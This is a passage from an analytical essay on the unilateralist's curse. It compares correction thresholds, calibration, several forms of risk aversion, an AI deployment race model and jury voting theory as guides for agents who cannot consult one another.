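| 10 | 89% | 93% | 9% | 23% |
| 50 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 4% |

With five players, the 5% rule cuts wrong openings of B from 16% to 5%, but the group misses so many rewards that its overall success rate falls from 86% to 80%. The rule sets the rate of wrong openings without regard to missed rewards, so an agent can't use it to find the best balance between the two errors. It would be the best rule for five players if a wrong opening were about four times as bad as a missed reward, and for fifty players if it were only about 1.3 times as bad. Anyone who applies the same 5% limit to both groups is therefore judging the relative harm of the two errors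 differently in each case, probably without noticing.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) object more generally, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, that people who run more tests or make more decisions are more likely to make at least one mistake, but this doesn't settle whether they should judge each case more strictly. They also cite a calculation by the economist Aleksey Tetenov, which shows that a decision-maker trying to limit the worst regret she could face would choose a 5% test only if she gave regret over a false alarm 102 times as much weight as regret over a missed effect.

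In their own model, Viviano and colleagues derive the correction from the cost of research. If a 5% level is right for a single test in drug approval, they calculate 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, compared with 2.5% and 1.7% under the Šidák correction. Without a correction, a company in the model could test many treatments in the hope of a lucky result. Well-meaning unilateralists have no such motive, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the comparison shows that even in statistics, the number of tests alone doesn't determine how strict each one should be.

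### How overconfident agents pass the threshold

So far, a player who was 82% sure was right 82% of the time. Now suppose one of the five players underestimates her chance of being wrong by half. When a signal has a 37% chance of being wrong, she thinks the chance is about 18%, so she passes the 82% threshold with signals that are right only 63% of the time.

She now imposes B in 37% of rounds, compared with 18% for each of the others. When the reward is in A, she imposes B four times as often as any one of them. She is one of five players but accounts for a third of all impositions and half of the wrong ones. When she acts, she is on average 91% sure and is right 82% of the time. She raises the group's rate of wrong openings from 16% to 25%.

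If all five players were overconfident in the same way, they would wrongly open B 52% of the time. That is still better than the 76% for naive players, so the threshold still helps somewhat. If the overconfident players knew about their bias, they could restore the original results by raising the threshold to 91%.

The same increase backfires if only one player is overconfident, because it makes the four accurate players too cautious. When all five require 91% confidence, wrong openings fall to 7%, but the group misses 31% of rewards in B. It opens the right box 81% of the time, compared with 84% if everyone stays at 82%.

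### Measuring and correcting confidence

A better remedy is for each agent to correct her own confidence. An agent is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. She can check this by recording her probabilities for many questions and comparing them with the outcomes. If she is right only 63% of the time when she feels 82% sure, she should treat that feeling as a probability of 63%. She can do this without discussing the sensitive initiative with anyone.

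However, she needs a long record to tell whether she is overconfident. In twenty cases where she felt 91% sure on average, an accurate player would expect about two mistakes and the overconfident player about four, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap would reach twice the typical sampling error only after roughly seventy such cases. Few people make seventy far-reaching decisions, and the results of those they make may be disputed for years.

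In practice, she would have to use a record of other judgements, such as forecasts of public events, and assume that her confidence is equally reliable when she judges her own project. This is a substantial assumption, because forecasting questions have clear answers and give regular feedback, while a unilateral initiative may be unlike anything she has judged before. A record of initiatives she has considered would be more relevant but one-sided, because she would rarely learn how the ones she rejected would have turned out.

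Good calibration also doesn't remove the need for a higher threshold. Suppose all five players are perfectly calibrated and use the 82% threshold. A player who imposes B is on average 91% sure, and she is right 91% of the time. When she is the only one to impose it, she is just as sure on average but right only 69% of the time, because the fact that the other four didn't act is evidence that her signal is wrong.

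## Being more averse to risk

A risk-averse agent may hold back from an initiative it thinks is good on average because the initiative could go very badly. In the model with normally distributed errors, Saad's third precaution, being more averse to risk, has exactly the same effect as raising the value threshold or the confidence threshold. For other kinds of initiative, the three precautions can lead to different decisions. If doing nothing is dangerous, greater risk aversion can even make an agent more willing to act.

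### The certainty equivalent

Economists usually describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, whose graph flattens as outcomes improve. Losing one unit of value therefore lowers her utility by more than gaining one unit raises it. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure result that an agent would find as good as the gamble. For a risk-averse agent, it is lower than the gamble's average result, and the difference is called the risk premium.

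*Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) related this premium to a measure of how sharply the utility function bends. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the measure as $-u''(x)/u'(x)$. The second derivative captures the bend, and dividing by the first makes the measure independent of the arbitrary scale of utility. For the exponential function $u(x) = -e^{-ax}$, the measure equals $a$ everywhere, so $a$ alone describes the agent's risk aversion.

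An even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 is worth 1 on average. An agent with $a = 0.5$ has a certainty equivalent of 0.13 and would narrowly accept the gamble. With $a = 1$, her certainty equivalent is −0.33, so she would refuse.

If the uncertain value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-aX}$ is $e^{-a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2}$, which gives a certainty equivalent of

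$$CE = \mu - \frac{a\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The agent subtracts half of $a$ times the variance from the average and acts if the result is positive.

### Where the three precautions coincide

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an agent with an estimate of $x$ should believe that the true value has a mean of $x/2$ and a variance of $1/2$. Her certainty equivalent is therefore $x/2 - a/4$, which is positive when $x > a/2$. A risk-averse agent who ignores everyone else behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent with a value threshold of $T$ if $a = 2T$.

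An estimate of $T$ also corresponds to a confidence of $\Phi(T/\sqrt2)$ that the initiative is good. The table restates the shared optimal thresholds in terms of the other two precautions.

| Number of agents | Value threshold | Equivalent risk aversion $a$ | Equivalent confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.1 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 86% |

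The three match because every initiative in this model leaves the agent equally uncertain. A higher estimate raises both the average and the probability of a good result, while the variance stays the same, so any cut-off on one measure corresponds to a cut-off on the others. An agent who applied all three at the levels shown for her group would be no more cautious than if she applied only one.

The agents in Bostrom and colleagues' calculation are not averse to risk. They hold back because the others' inaction is evidence against the initiative. Risk aversion can produce the same caution, but without that inference. An agent who also dislikes risk for its own sake needs to allow for both. With $a = 1$, her threshold would be 0.5 if she were alone and, by the same method as before, about 1.36 in a group of five agents like herself.

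Whether risk aversion produces the right threshold also depends on scale. If all the values and errors in the model doubled, the best threshold for five agents would double to 2.26. But the variance would quadruple, so an agent with the same degree of risk aversion $a$ would raise her threshold to 4.52. A degree of risk aversion that is right for small initiatives is therefore too strict for large ones.

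### Where they part

Real initiatives differ in how uncertain they are and in how far apart their good and bad outcomes are. Suppose an agent knows the odds of each initiative below and could use a confidence threshold of 90%, a value threshold of 1, or exponential utility.

| Initiative | Average value | 90% confidence threshold | Value threshold of 1 | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of +1, 5% chance of −100 | −4.05 | Passes | Fails | Fails at any degree |
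| Certain gain of 0.1 | +0.1 | Passes | Fails | Passes at any degree |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −4 | +4.4 | Fails | Passes | Passes if $a$ is below 0.21 |

The confidence threshold permits the initiative with a 5% chance of disaster because it doesn't account for the size of the loss. Someone who undertook a hundred such initiatives could expect 95 small gains and five disasters, for a total of −405. A confidence threshold is safe only if the agent adjusts it to the stakes, as the break-even formula does.

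Only the value threshold rules out the certain gain of 0.1, and here the threshold seems to serve no purpose. In the normal model, the agent should distrust small estimates because an error could easily have produced them. If the agent knows that the gain is certain, other people's inaction can't count against it and may only mean that they didn't notice the opportunity.

The gamble with a 40% chance of losing 4 is the hardest case. An agent with $a = 0.1$ values it at about +2, and one with $a = 0.3$ at about −1. Two people who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, and no further fact about the initiative would settle the disagreement.

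Choosing $a$ to fit one such case can drastically affect choices in others. An agent with $a = 0.21$, who is indifferent to this gamble, would refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing 3.3, however much she might otherwise gain. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so beyond some point further gains hardly count, while the weight of losses keeps growing. To tell whether her $a$ was reasonable, she would need some idea of the largest stakes she might face.

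### Giving worse outcomes more weight

A concave utility function makes an agent cautious by changing how much each outcome is worth to her. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, in which an agent can be cautious by giving more weight to what happens in the worse cases, without changing what each outcome is worth. Her example is a person choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

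The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. The start-up guarantees at least 1, has an 80% chance of adding 3 more, a 30% chance of adding a further 2, and a 1% chance of adding a last 1. Weighting each improvement by its probability gives the ordinary expected utility, 4.01, which is slightly better than the stable job. Buchak instead weights it by $r(p)$, a function that shows how much the agent cares about benefits she will get with probability $p$. With $r(p) = p^2$, an 80% chance counts as 64% and a 30% chance as 9%, and the start-up is worth

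$$1 + 0.64 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 3.10.$$

The stable job's benefit is certain, so it is still worth 4, and this person takes it. With $r(p) = \sqrt p$, which gives more weight to the better outcomes, the start-up would be worth 4.88.

Squaring the probabilities means valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries. In the normal model, this gives a value threshold of about 0.80, close to the 0.82 that is best for three agents. It also avoids the scaling problem of exponential utility, because doubling all the values and errors doubles the threshold.

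For an initiative that gains $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $L$, an agent who applies $r$ to these values should act when

$$r(p) > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

This is the break-even rule of the last section with $r(p)$ in place of $p$. With $r(p) = p^2$ and equal stakes, the agent must be 71% sure instead of 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, she must be 87% sure instead of 75%. For initiatives with two outcomes, Buchak's kind of risk aversion is therefore a confidence threshold that depends on the stakes. The agent accepts the 60% chance of gaining 10, which needs a probability of only 53%, and rejects the 95% chance of gaining 1 at the risk of losing 100.

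The theory is meant to accommodate choices that many people find reasonable but ordinary expected utility theory cannot explain. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* gives the Allais paradox as an example. Someone prefers a guaranteed acceptable prize to a gamble that would probably give her the same prize, might give her a better one, and has a tiny chance of giving her a bad one. Yet she prefers a 10% chance of the better prize to a slightly higher chance of the acceptable one. Expected utility theory cannot allow both preferences, whatever utilities she assigns to the three prizes. Buchak's theory can allow both if $r(p) = p^2$, because losing a guarantee then counts for much more than losing one percentage point of a small chance.

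But *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that the theory violates Betweenness, the principle that an agent who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance pick one of them. With $r(p) = p^2$, a certain gain of 1 and a 50% chance of gaining 4 are both worth 1, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth only 0.75. This matters for agents whose evidence is only ever favourable or unfavourable, because their best policy may be to act on only a random share of favourable signals. A risk-weighted agent would count the randomising itself against that policy.

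### Aversion to having made things worse

All the comparisons so far have treated inaction as having a certain value of zero. This makes sense if the agent cares about the difference she makes. An agent who cares how the world turns out must also count the risks that exist whatever she does. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from not wanting one's own actions to achieve nothing or cause harm.

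*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that aversion to risk in one's own contribution conflicts with pure benevolence. In one example, a coin toss will leave the world worth 10 after heads or 0 after tails if the agent does nothing. Option A adds 10 either way, leaving 20 after heads and 10 after tails. Option B adds nothing after heads and, say, 21 after tails, leaving 10 or 21. Both options give an even chance of a world worth 10, but the other possible outcome is 21 under B and 20 under A. Anyone who cares only about the world should therefore choose B.

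An agent who looks at her own contribution sees a certain gain of 10 from A and an even chance of 0 or 21 from B. If her utility is the square root of the difference she makes, A has an expected utility of 3.16 and B has 2.29. She chooses A because it guarantees that she makes a difference, even though that does nothing to protect the world.

The harm to a group is clearer in their example of Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, say 0.1 of a life. The risky option saves either none or four. If both men choose the risky option, exactly one succeeds, so together they save four lives for certain. If both choose the safe one, they achieve only 3.8. But each man, considering only his own choice, compares a certain 1.9 with an even chance of 0 or 4, and with exponential utility an $a$ of about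 0.05 is enough to make him choose the safe option.

If both agents were instead averse to risk in the total, each would want to match the other's choice. They might both choose the safe option if each expected the other to, but they could also both choose the risky one, and neither would then have a reason to change. When each is averse to risk in their own contribution, they can't settle on the risky option, because each prefers the safe one whatever the other does. Greaves and colleagues therefore blame the preference itself, not a failure to communicate. They find a similar conflict when agents avoid unknown probabilities in what they personally achieve.

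The loss can be much larger when there are many separate initiatives. Suppose a hundred agents each have an independent initiative with a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −4. If all go ahead, the expected total is 440, and the chance of overall harm is less than one in a billion. If each holds back because she can't accept a 40% chance of having done harm, the world loses nearly all of that benefit for almost no reduction in risk. But if the initiatives would all succeed or fail together, the group faces a 40% chance of losing 400, and someone who cares only about the total has good reason to hesitate.

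In a unilateralist situation, an agent's dislike of having caused harm may still be useful, because it makes her more reluctant to act. Her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and then she alone is responsible for the result, which people may want to avoid. But her reluctance may be stronger or weaker than the situation calls for, since the right correction depends on how many others could act and how accurate they are.

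### When inaction is the riskier choice

Aversion to bad outcomes favours restraint only if restraint makes bad outcomes less likely. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, and that an initiative would halve this chance but bring a certain loss of 6. The expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and 11 from acting, so a risk-neutral agent does nothing. An agent with exponential utility and $a = 0.02$ finds doing nothing as bad as a certain loss of about 25, and acting as bad as a certain loss of about 20. She therefore goes ahead with an initiative whose estimated value is −1, which either a higher value threshold or a higher confidence threshold would have ruled out.

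An agent who dreads making things worse herself would refuse, since 95% of the time she would have spent 6 for nothing. Being more averse to risk can therefore lead to opposite choices in this case, depending on which risk the agent has in mind. Greaves and colleagues also note that it may be unclear what counts as doing nothing. *Better difference-making views*, which tries to repair such preferences, suggests that an agent could treat any of her options as the baseline, without giving inaction a special status.

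Risk aversion also backfires when each agent can block a joint project. Suppose a project worth +1 goes ahead only if none of five agents vetoes it, and a veto leaves things as they are. If each agent vetoes whenever its own estimate is negative, the project goes ahead 42% of the time. The best correction is to veto only if an estimate is below −1.13, which raises the figure to 92%. Risk-averse agents with $a = 2.26$ would instead veto whenever their estimates were below +1.13, and the project would go ahead only 2% of the time.

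Restraint may also leave the field to someone more reckless. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two risk-neutral actors to deploy advanced AI. The winner gets a prize worth $V$ and pays a cost $I$, and the loser gets nothing. If the winner's system is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them $D$. An actor believes that her own system would be safe with probability $\pi_s$ and her rival's with probability $\pi_r$. Comparing the payoffs from leading and following, she should deploy first if

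$$V > \frac{I - D(\pi_s - \pi_r)}{\pi_s}.$$

If she thinks both systems are equally safe, $D$ disappears from the formula, because the catastrophe would be just as likely whoever went first. If she thinks hers is safer, a larger catastrophe lowers her threshold. Tan calls this extra incentive, $D(\pi_s - \pi_r)$, the saviour premium. With a cost of 10, a catastrophe of 100, and safety probabilities of 90% for herself and 80% for her rival, the premium lowers the threshold from 11.1 to zero, so she would deploy for any prize, however small.

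This depends on the rival deploying if she doesn't. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace and a larger catastrophe raises the threshold for striking first. Cases between these two extremes fit the same arithmetic. If the rival would deploy with probability $q$ when she waits, and no catastrophe follows when neither deploys, fear of catastrophe lowers her threshold only when

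$$q(1-\pi_r) > 1-\pi_s.$$

The left side is the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe, and the right side is the chance that acting does. With the same safety probabilities, the condition holds only if the rival is more than 50% likely to go ahead. At exactly 50% the threshold is back to 11.1, and if the rival would certainly wait, it is 22.2. An actor who gives catastrophe extra weight in effect uses a larger $D$, so greater aversion to risk makes her more inclined to deploy when the condition holds and to wait when it doesn't.

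Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, though the race differs from Bostrom and colleagues' model in having a private prize and a value that depends on who acts. Both models are sensitive to error. In the race, each actor may believe it is the safer one, but at most one can be right. If the systems are in fact equally safe at 90%, underrating the rival by ten percentage points is enough to remove the whole threshold in the example. An agent who cites a careless rival as her reason to act therefore needs good evidence about the rival's safety and intentions, both of which are hard to assess when she cannot consult others.

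### When agents differ in their tolerance of risk

So far, the agents in each group have mostly had the same attitude to risk. When attitudes vary, as *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* predicts they will in practice, the least risk-averse agent tends to decide for everyone.

This problem can arise without any errors of judgement. Suppose that five agents all know that the initiative has a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −4. If four have an $a$ of 0.3 and the fifth has an $a$ of 0.1, only the fifth will go ahead. She can't correct for this by treating the others' inaction as evidence about the initiative, because it reflects only their greater aversion to risk.

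Differences in attitude also add to the effect of errors. In the normal model, if five agents have $a$ values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so value thresholds from 0 to 2, the chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 is 24%. If all five had the average value of 2, it would be 11%. The boldest agent alone would act 16% of the time, and the most cautious about 0.1% of the time.

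Appeals for more caution therefore achieve little unless they reach the boldest members of a group. If the most cautious of the five decided never to act, the chance of a mistake would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the boldest raised her $a$ from 0 to 1, it would fall from 24% to about 16%. Unfortunately, people who take such advice seriously are presumably more cautious than average already.

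Even when all the agents care only about the total result, different attitudes to risk can leave everyone worse off. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Hong is risk-averse and Liu is risk-neutral, and a coin toss affects the number of lives they save. If both leave things as they are, they save 50 lives after heads and 150 after tails. Hong can reduce the spread by slightly lowering the average, and Liu can widen it and slightly raise the average. Each prefers to do so whatever the other does. Their effects on the spread cancel, but the average falls by one life, so they save 49 or 149.

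A cautious agent should also infer less from the inaction of people who are even more cautious. If four others act only on estimates above 2, their inaction is weak evidence that an initiative is bad, since they would pass over most good ones too. A risk-neutral fifth agent then does best with a threshold of about 0.36, far below the 1.13 that would be best if all five used the same threshold.

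## Where to set the threshold when the others are unknown

In the model with normally distributed errors, the best threshold for one of five agents can lie anywhere from 0 to about 3.3, depending on what the other four do. An agent who cannot consult the others has to choose a threshold without knowing what they will do, and Saad's three precautions don't include a way to choose it. The usual method, which he also recommends, is to value the initiative as if nobody else will act, so that her choice determines the outcome. This gives an exact threshold if all the agents reason the same way and know roughly how many they are. If she can't rely on that, a modest increase in her threshold is safer than a very large one.

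### Bidding as if one had already won

Suppose five companies bid for an oil field that is worth 100 million dollars to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10 million. The highest of the five estimates averages about 112 million, so if each company bids its own estimate, the winner overpays by about 12 million on average.

Bid shading avoids this loss. A company with an estimate of 120 million works out what the field would be worth if 120 million were the highest of the five estimates. If all values seemed about equally likely beforehand, the answer is about 108 million, and the company should bid no more than that. It can assume its estimate is the highest without knowing its rivals' estimates, because it pays only if it wins, and in that case the assumption is probably true.

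Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to unilateralist situations, where an agent should value the initiative as if her own estimate were the highest in the group. In their model, an agent with an estimate of 2 expects a value of 1 on her own evidence. If hers is the highest of five estimates, the expected value falls to about 0.6, so she should still act. An agent with an estimate of 0.5 expects 0.25 on her own evidence but about −0.4 if hers is the highest, so she should not act. On that assumption, the expected value is zero at an estimate of 1.13, which is the optimal shared threshold for five agents. An agent can therefore make the right decision without calculating the threshold, if the others follow the same rule.

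Strictly, her choice is decisive when the other four estimates fall below the threshold, not merely below her own. The two assumptions are identical if her estimate is exactly at the threshold, and they lead to the same decision if it is above or below.

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, give a more general form of this condition. They study juries whose members receive evidence of varying strength, under rules that require some fixed number of votes to convict. If one vote is enough, each juror is in the position of a unilateralist. Let $f(s)$ be the probability density of evidence with strength $s$, and $F(s)$ the probability that the evidence is no stronger than $s$. The shared cut-off $s^*$ then satisfies

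$$\left(\frac{F(s^*\mid \text{bad})}{F(s^*\mid \text{good})}\right)^{N-1} \frac{f(s^*\mid \text{bad})}{f(s^*\mid \text{good})} = C,$$

where $C$ compares the cost of missing good initiatives with the cost of undertaking bad ones, allowing for how common each kind is. The second fraction is the agent's own evidence, and the first is the evidence from one other agent's inaction. With $C = 1$, the equation for the two-box game is a special case.

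Under mild assumptions about the evidence, Duggan and Martinelli prove that only one such cut-off exists, and that no other strategy that all the agents share gives a better expected result. Agents who cannot communicate, but who know the same facts about their situation, can therefore each calculate the cut-off and reach the same answer.

The theory also permits the absurd outcome in which all five agents act whatever their evidence. No agent's choice is ever decisive, because the other four will act anyway. Reasoning from the decisive case therefore gives none of them a reason to hold back, even though all five would do much better if they changed together. An agent who suspects that the others think exactly as she does has to consider both what her own choice changes and what would happen if they all followed her policy.

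### When silence stops meaning anything

Decisions are also harder when evidence can only be favourable or unfavourable, because this creates a loop of reasoning, which *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* illustrates with fifteen scientists. Each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time, so a favourable one gives odds of 3 to 1 that publication would be beneficial. If the other fourteen would publish on any favourable impression, their silence changes the odds to about 1.6 million to 1 against. If they would stay silent whatever they thought, the odds remain 3 to 1 in favour.

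The essay resolves this loop with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis of juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror can prevent a conviction, just as one scientist can publish the paper. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict, and those votes are evidence that she is wrong. Jurors who reason strategically may therefore vote to convict against their own evidence, as many participants did in the laboratory juries of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000).

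In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability $a$ that makes her indifferent in the decisive case:

$$3\left(\frac{1-0.75a}{1-0.25a}\right)^{14} = 1.$$

The fraction is the chance that another scientist stays silent when the paper is beneficial, divided by the chance that they stay silent when it is harmful. The solution is $a = 0.145$. At that rate, each silence multiplies the odds that the paper is beneficial by 0.92, and fourteen silences reduce them from 3:1 to even.

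| Number of scientists | Chance of publishing on a favourable impression | Harmful papers published | Beneficial papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 42% | 19% |

Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time, so the correction prevents more than half of these mistakes. But beyond two scientists, each additional scientist increases the share of beneficial papers the group misses and barely reduces the share of harmful papers it publishes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in juries, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the number of jurors.

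A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Duggan and Martinelli note that when jurors have only two possible signals, a single non-binding straw vote lets them share everything they know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that, under some conditions, jurors who can communicate will vote sincerely and unanimous verdicts will produce fewer errors than any other voting rule. So an agent who could safely exchange even a yes or a no with the others would have a strong reason to do so before relying on these calculations.

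Graded evidence can also overcome the problem in large groups. *Convergence results for unanimous voting* (Martinelli, 2002) derives a condition that unanimous juries must meet to approach the correct verdict as they grow. Roughly, some of the possible evidence must be close to conclusive. The condition is equivalent to one that the economist Paul Milgrom had found for auctions. The evidence in the two-box game meets it, unlike the scientists' evidence.

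Oddly, no individual scientist has to follow the group's solution. In his 2012 report, Armstrong proves that when the best shared strategy involves chance, one agent can change her own probabilities without affecting the expected result. If fourteen scientists each publish 15% of the time when their impression is favourable, the fifteenth can publish every time hers is. Harmful publications then rise from 43% to 55%, missed benefits fall from 18% to 5%, and the average error rate stays at 30%. The average would also be 30% if she never published. The 15% figure is therefore little help to a scientist deciding by herself, because it is the right policy only for all fifteen together.

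### What the others would do

In the normal model, agents with graded estimates don't need to randomise, but the best threshold still depends heavily on how the others behave. The table shows the best threshold for one of five agents when the other four all use the threshold on the left.

| The other four act on | Best threshold for the fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Estimates above 3.29 | 0.03 |
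| Estimates above 2 | 0.36 |
| Estimates above 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Estimates above 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Any positive estimate | 3.29 |

The more readily the others would act, the more their inaction counts against the initiative. An agent who expects the others to be naive should act only if her estimate is at least 3.29. If she expects them to use that threshold too, she should act on almost any positive estimate. If she expects them to do the same, her best threshold is back at about 3.2. The sequence keeps alternating and never approaches the shared threshold of 1.13, so she can't find it by repeatedly choosing the best response to what she expects the others to do. She has to look for a threshold that is her best choice when everyone else uses it too.

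Agents who all wrongly assume that the others are naive can do worse than agents who are all naive. Suppose all five agents make this assumption and set their thresholds at 3.29. They then undertake an initiative worth +1 only about 5% of the time, and one worth +2 about 40% of the time. Their average result is 0.07, compared with 0.21 for five naive agents and 0.33 for five who use a threshold of 1.13.

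For an agent who doesn't know how the others behave, it helps to compare the average results of different thresholds in each case.

| Her threshold | Others never act | Others use 1.13 | Others are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 3.29 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Even when the other four agents are naive, a threshold of 3.29 does hardly better than 1.13, because one of the four usually acts whatever the fifth decides. If the others never act, a threshold of 3.29 loses nearly all the benefit the fifth could have produced. For an agent choosing only her own threshold, setting it too high is therefore a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

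A threshold of about 0.4 comes within roughly 0.01 of the best available result in all three cases, so an agent who only wanted to limit her worst possible loss would do well to choose it. But if all five agents did so, their average result would be 0.27, compared with the 0.33 they could have had. Her choice should therefore depend on whether she regards the others' behaviour as fixed or expects them to reason as she does. If they belong to the same profession and have read the same advice, the second assumption seems more reasonable, and a threshold of 1.13 is the better choice.

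### How many others there are

Armstrong uses geoengineering to show how uncertain the size of a group can be. Spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet so cheaply that any country could do it, and he suggests that most cities could probably afford it too. But the shared optimal threshold rises slowly with the number of agents, from about 1.8 with twenty to about 3.2 with a thousand, so a rough estimate of the number is enough for large groups.

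The difference between one agent and a few matters more. Suppose that half of all initiatives are open to only one agent and the other half to ten, and that an agent cannot tell which kind she faces. The best threshold is then about 1.0, closer to the 1.5 that is best for ten agents than to the 0 that is best for one. It yields an average of 0.22 on initiatives open to one agent, compared with 0.28 if she knew she was alone. On initiatives open to ten, it yields 0.31, compared with 0.34 if they knew their number.

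Duggan and Martinelli mention work by the economist Roger Myerson that treats the number of voters as random, with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. An agent can treat the number of others the same way, and then she needs to estimate only the average. If the average is $M$, and each of the others would act on an initiative of value $V$ with probability $p(V)$, the chance that none of them acts is $e^{-Mp(V)}$. With an average of four, the shared optimal threshold is just under 1, compared with 1.13 when she knows that there are exactly four others.

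A scientist can often estimate this number without contacting anyone, by counting the laboratories that have the necessary equipment or looking at how often other groups have independently made discoveries like hers. However, she may overlook people outside her field, and secrecy hides the groups most likely to be working on the same thing.

### Shared errors and unequal judgement

Shared errors lower the best threshold in the normal model, as they do in the two-box game. Each agent's error has a part that all the agents share and a private part, and only the private part calls for a correction. With five agents, the best threshold falls from 1.13 to about 0.8 if the shared part accounts for half of the variance, and to about 0.4 if it accounts for 90%.

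Overestimating how independent the errors are does little harm here. If half of the variance came from shared errors, five agents using a threshold of 1.13 would average 0.29, compared with 0.30 at the best threshold. Shared errors are the larger problem because no threshold corrects them, so the group does worse than the 0.33 it could reach if the errors were fully independent.

Duggan and Martinelli left correlated evidence for later work. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, allow any kind of dependence between jurors. They show that if some set of fixed strategies makes a jury almost certain to be right as it grows, some equilibrium does too. This is reassuring about what rational agents could achieve in principle, but it doesn't specify where an isolated agent should set her threshold.

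Differences in reliability have a much larger effect. Suppose four agents use a threshold of 1.13, and the fifth agent's errors are twice as large as theirs. She needs an estimate of about 4.7 before acting, and fewer than 2% of her estimates will be that high. If her errors were half as large as theirs, she would need only about 0.27. An agent with worse judgement than the others should therefore almost always be guided by their inaction, but one with better judgement can mostly ignore it.

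People may not know which of these descriptions fits them. Suppose that half the agents have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all use a threshold of 1.13. On an initiative worth −1, a more reliable agent acts about 1.7% of the time and a less reliable one about 14% of the time. If an agent knows only that she favoured such an initiative, the probability that she is one of the less reliable agents is about 90%.

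So an agent who finds that nobody else will act has reason to doubt her own ability as well as her estimate of this initiative. Less reliable agents may also carry out projects badly, which is another reason to set a higher threshold even if the idea is sound.

### Whether the others have had their chance

In game theory, the timing of moves matters only through its effect on what each player knows. An agent who can't observe the others therefore reasons the same way whether they decided yesterday or will decide tomorrow. But these calculations assume that the others know about the opportunity and will act if they judge it good enough.

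Other people's inaction is weaker evidence against acting if they may not have noticed the opportunity. Suppose a scientist has a favourable impression of publishing, her impressions are right 75% of the time, and she has four naive colleagues whose impressions are equally reliable. If all four considered publishing and did nothing, the odds that publication would be beneficial fall from 3 to 1 in favour to 27 to 1 against. If each had only an even chance of having considered it, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 against. If the chance was only one in four, the odds are still about 1.7 to 1 in favour, and she should publish if the stakes are equal.

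An agent who made a discovery last week should infer little from the fact that nobody has published it, but much more from other people's failure to use an option that has been obvious for ten years. Their reasons also matter, because people may do nothing if they lack money, fear legal trouble or think somebody else is better placed to act. Someone who would have done nothing regardless of her opinion of an initiative provides as little evidence about its merits as someone who never heard of it.

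Sometimes the others are likely to act eventually, and an agent's choice affects only the timing of the initiative. Suppose five organisations each estimate the best date to launch a campaign, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of two years. If each plans to launch on its own estimated date, the first launch comes on average about 2.3 years too early. As with estimates of value, an organisation that is about to go first should suppose that its date is the earliest of the five and move it back accordingly. The further ahead of the others it expects to be, the stronger the evidence that it is moving too soon.

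### Rules that need fewer numbers

Bostrom and colleagues propose several rules that avoid such calculations. One is to imagine a majority vote among everyone who could undertake the initiative, and to act only if the vote would favour it. To use this rule, an agent needs some knowledge of what the others think, but doesn't need to know how many agents there are or how large their errors are.

This rule doesn't help an agent who knows only her own estimate. That estimate is her best evidence about the others' estimates, so she will expect to win the vote whenever it is positive, and she will behave exactly like a naive agent. In the five-agent model, an agent whose estimate is barely above zero is already more than 60% sure that she would win. The rule matches the shared optimal threshold only if she must be about 82% sure of winning before she acts.

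It works better if she has independent information about the others' views. For example, she may know from published guidelines or past disputes that most people in her field oppose disclosures of a certain kind. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help even when agents overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as those who are unusually optimistic realise that they are.
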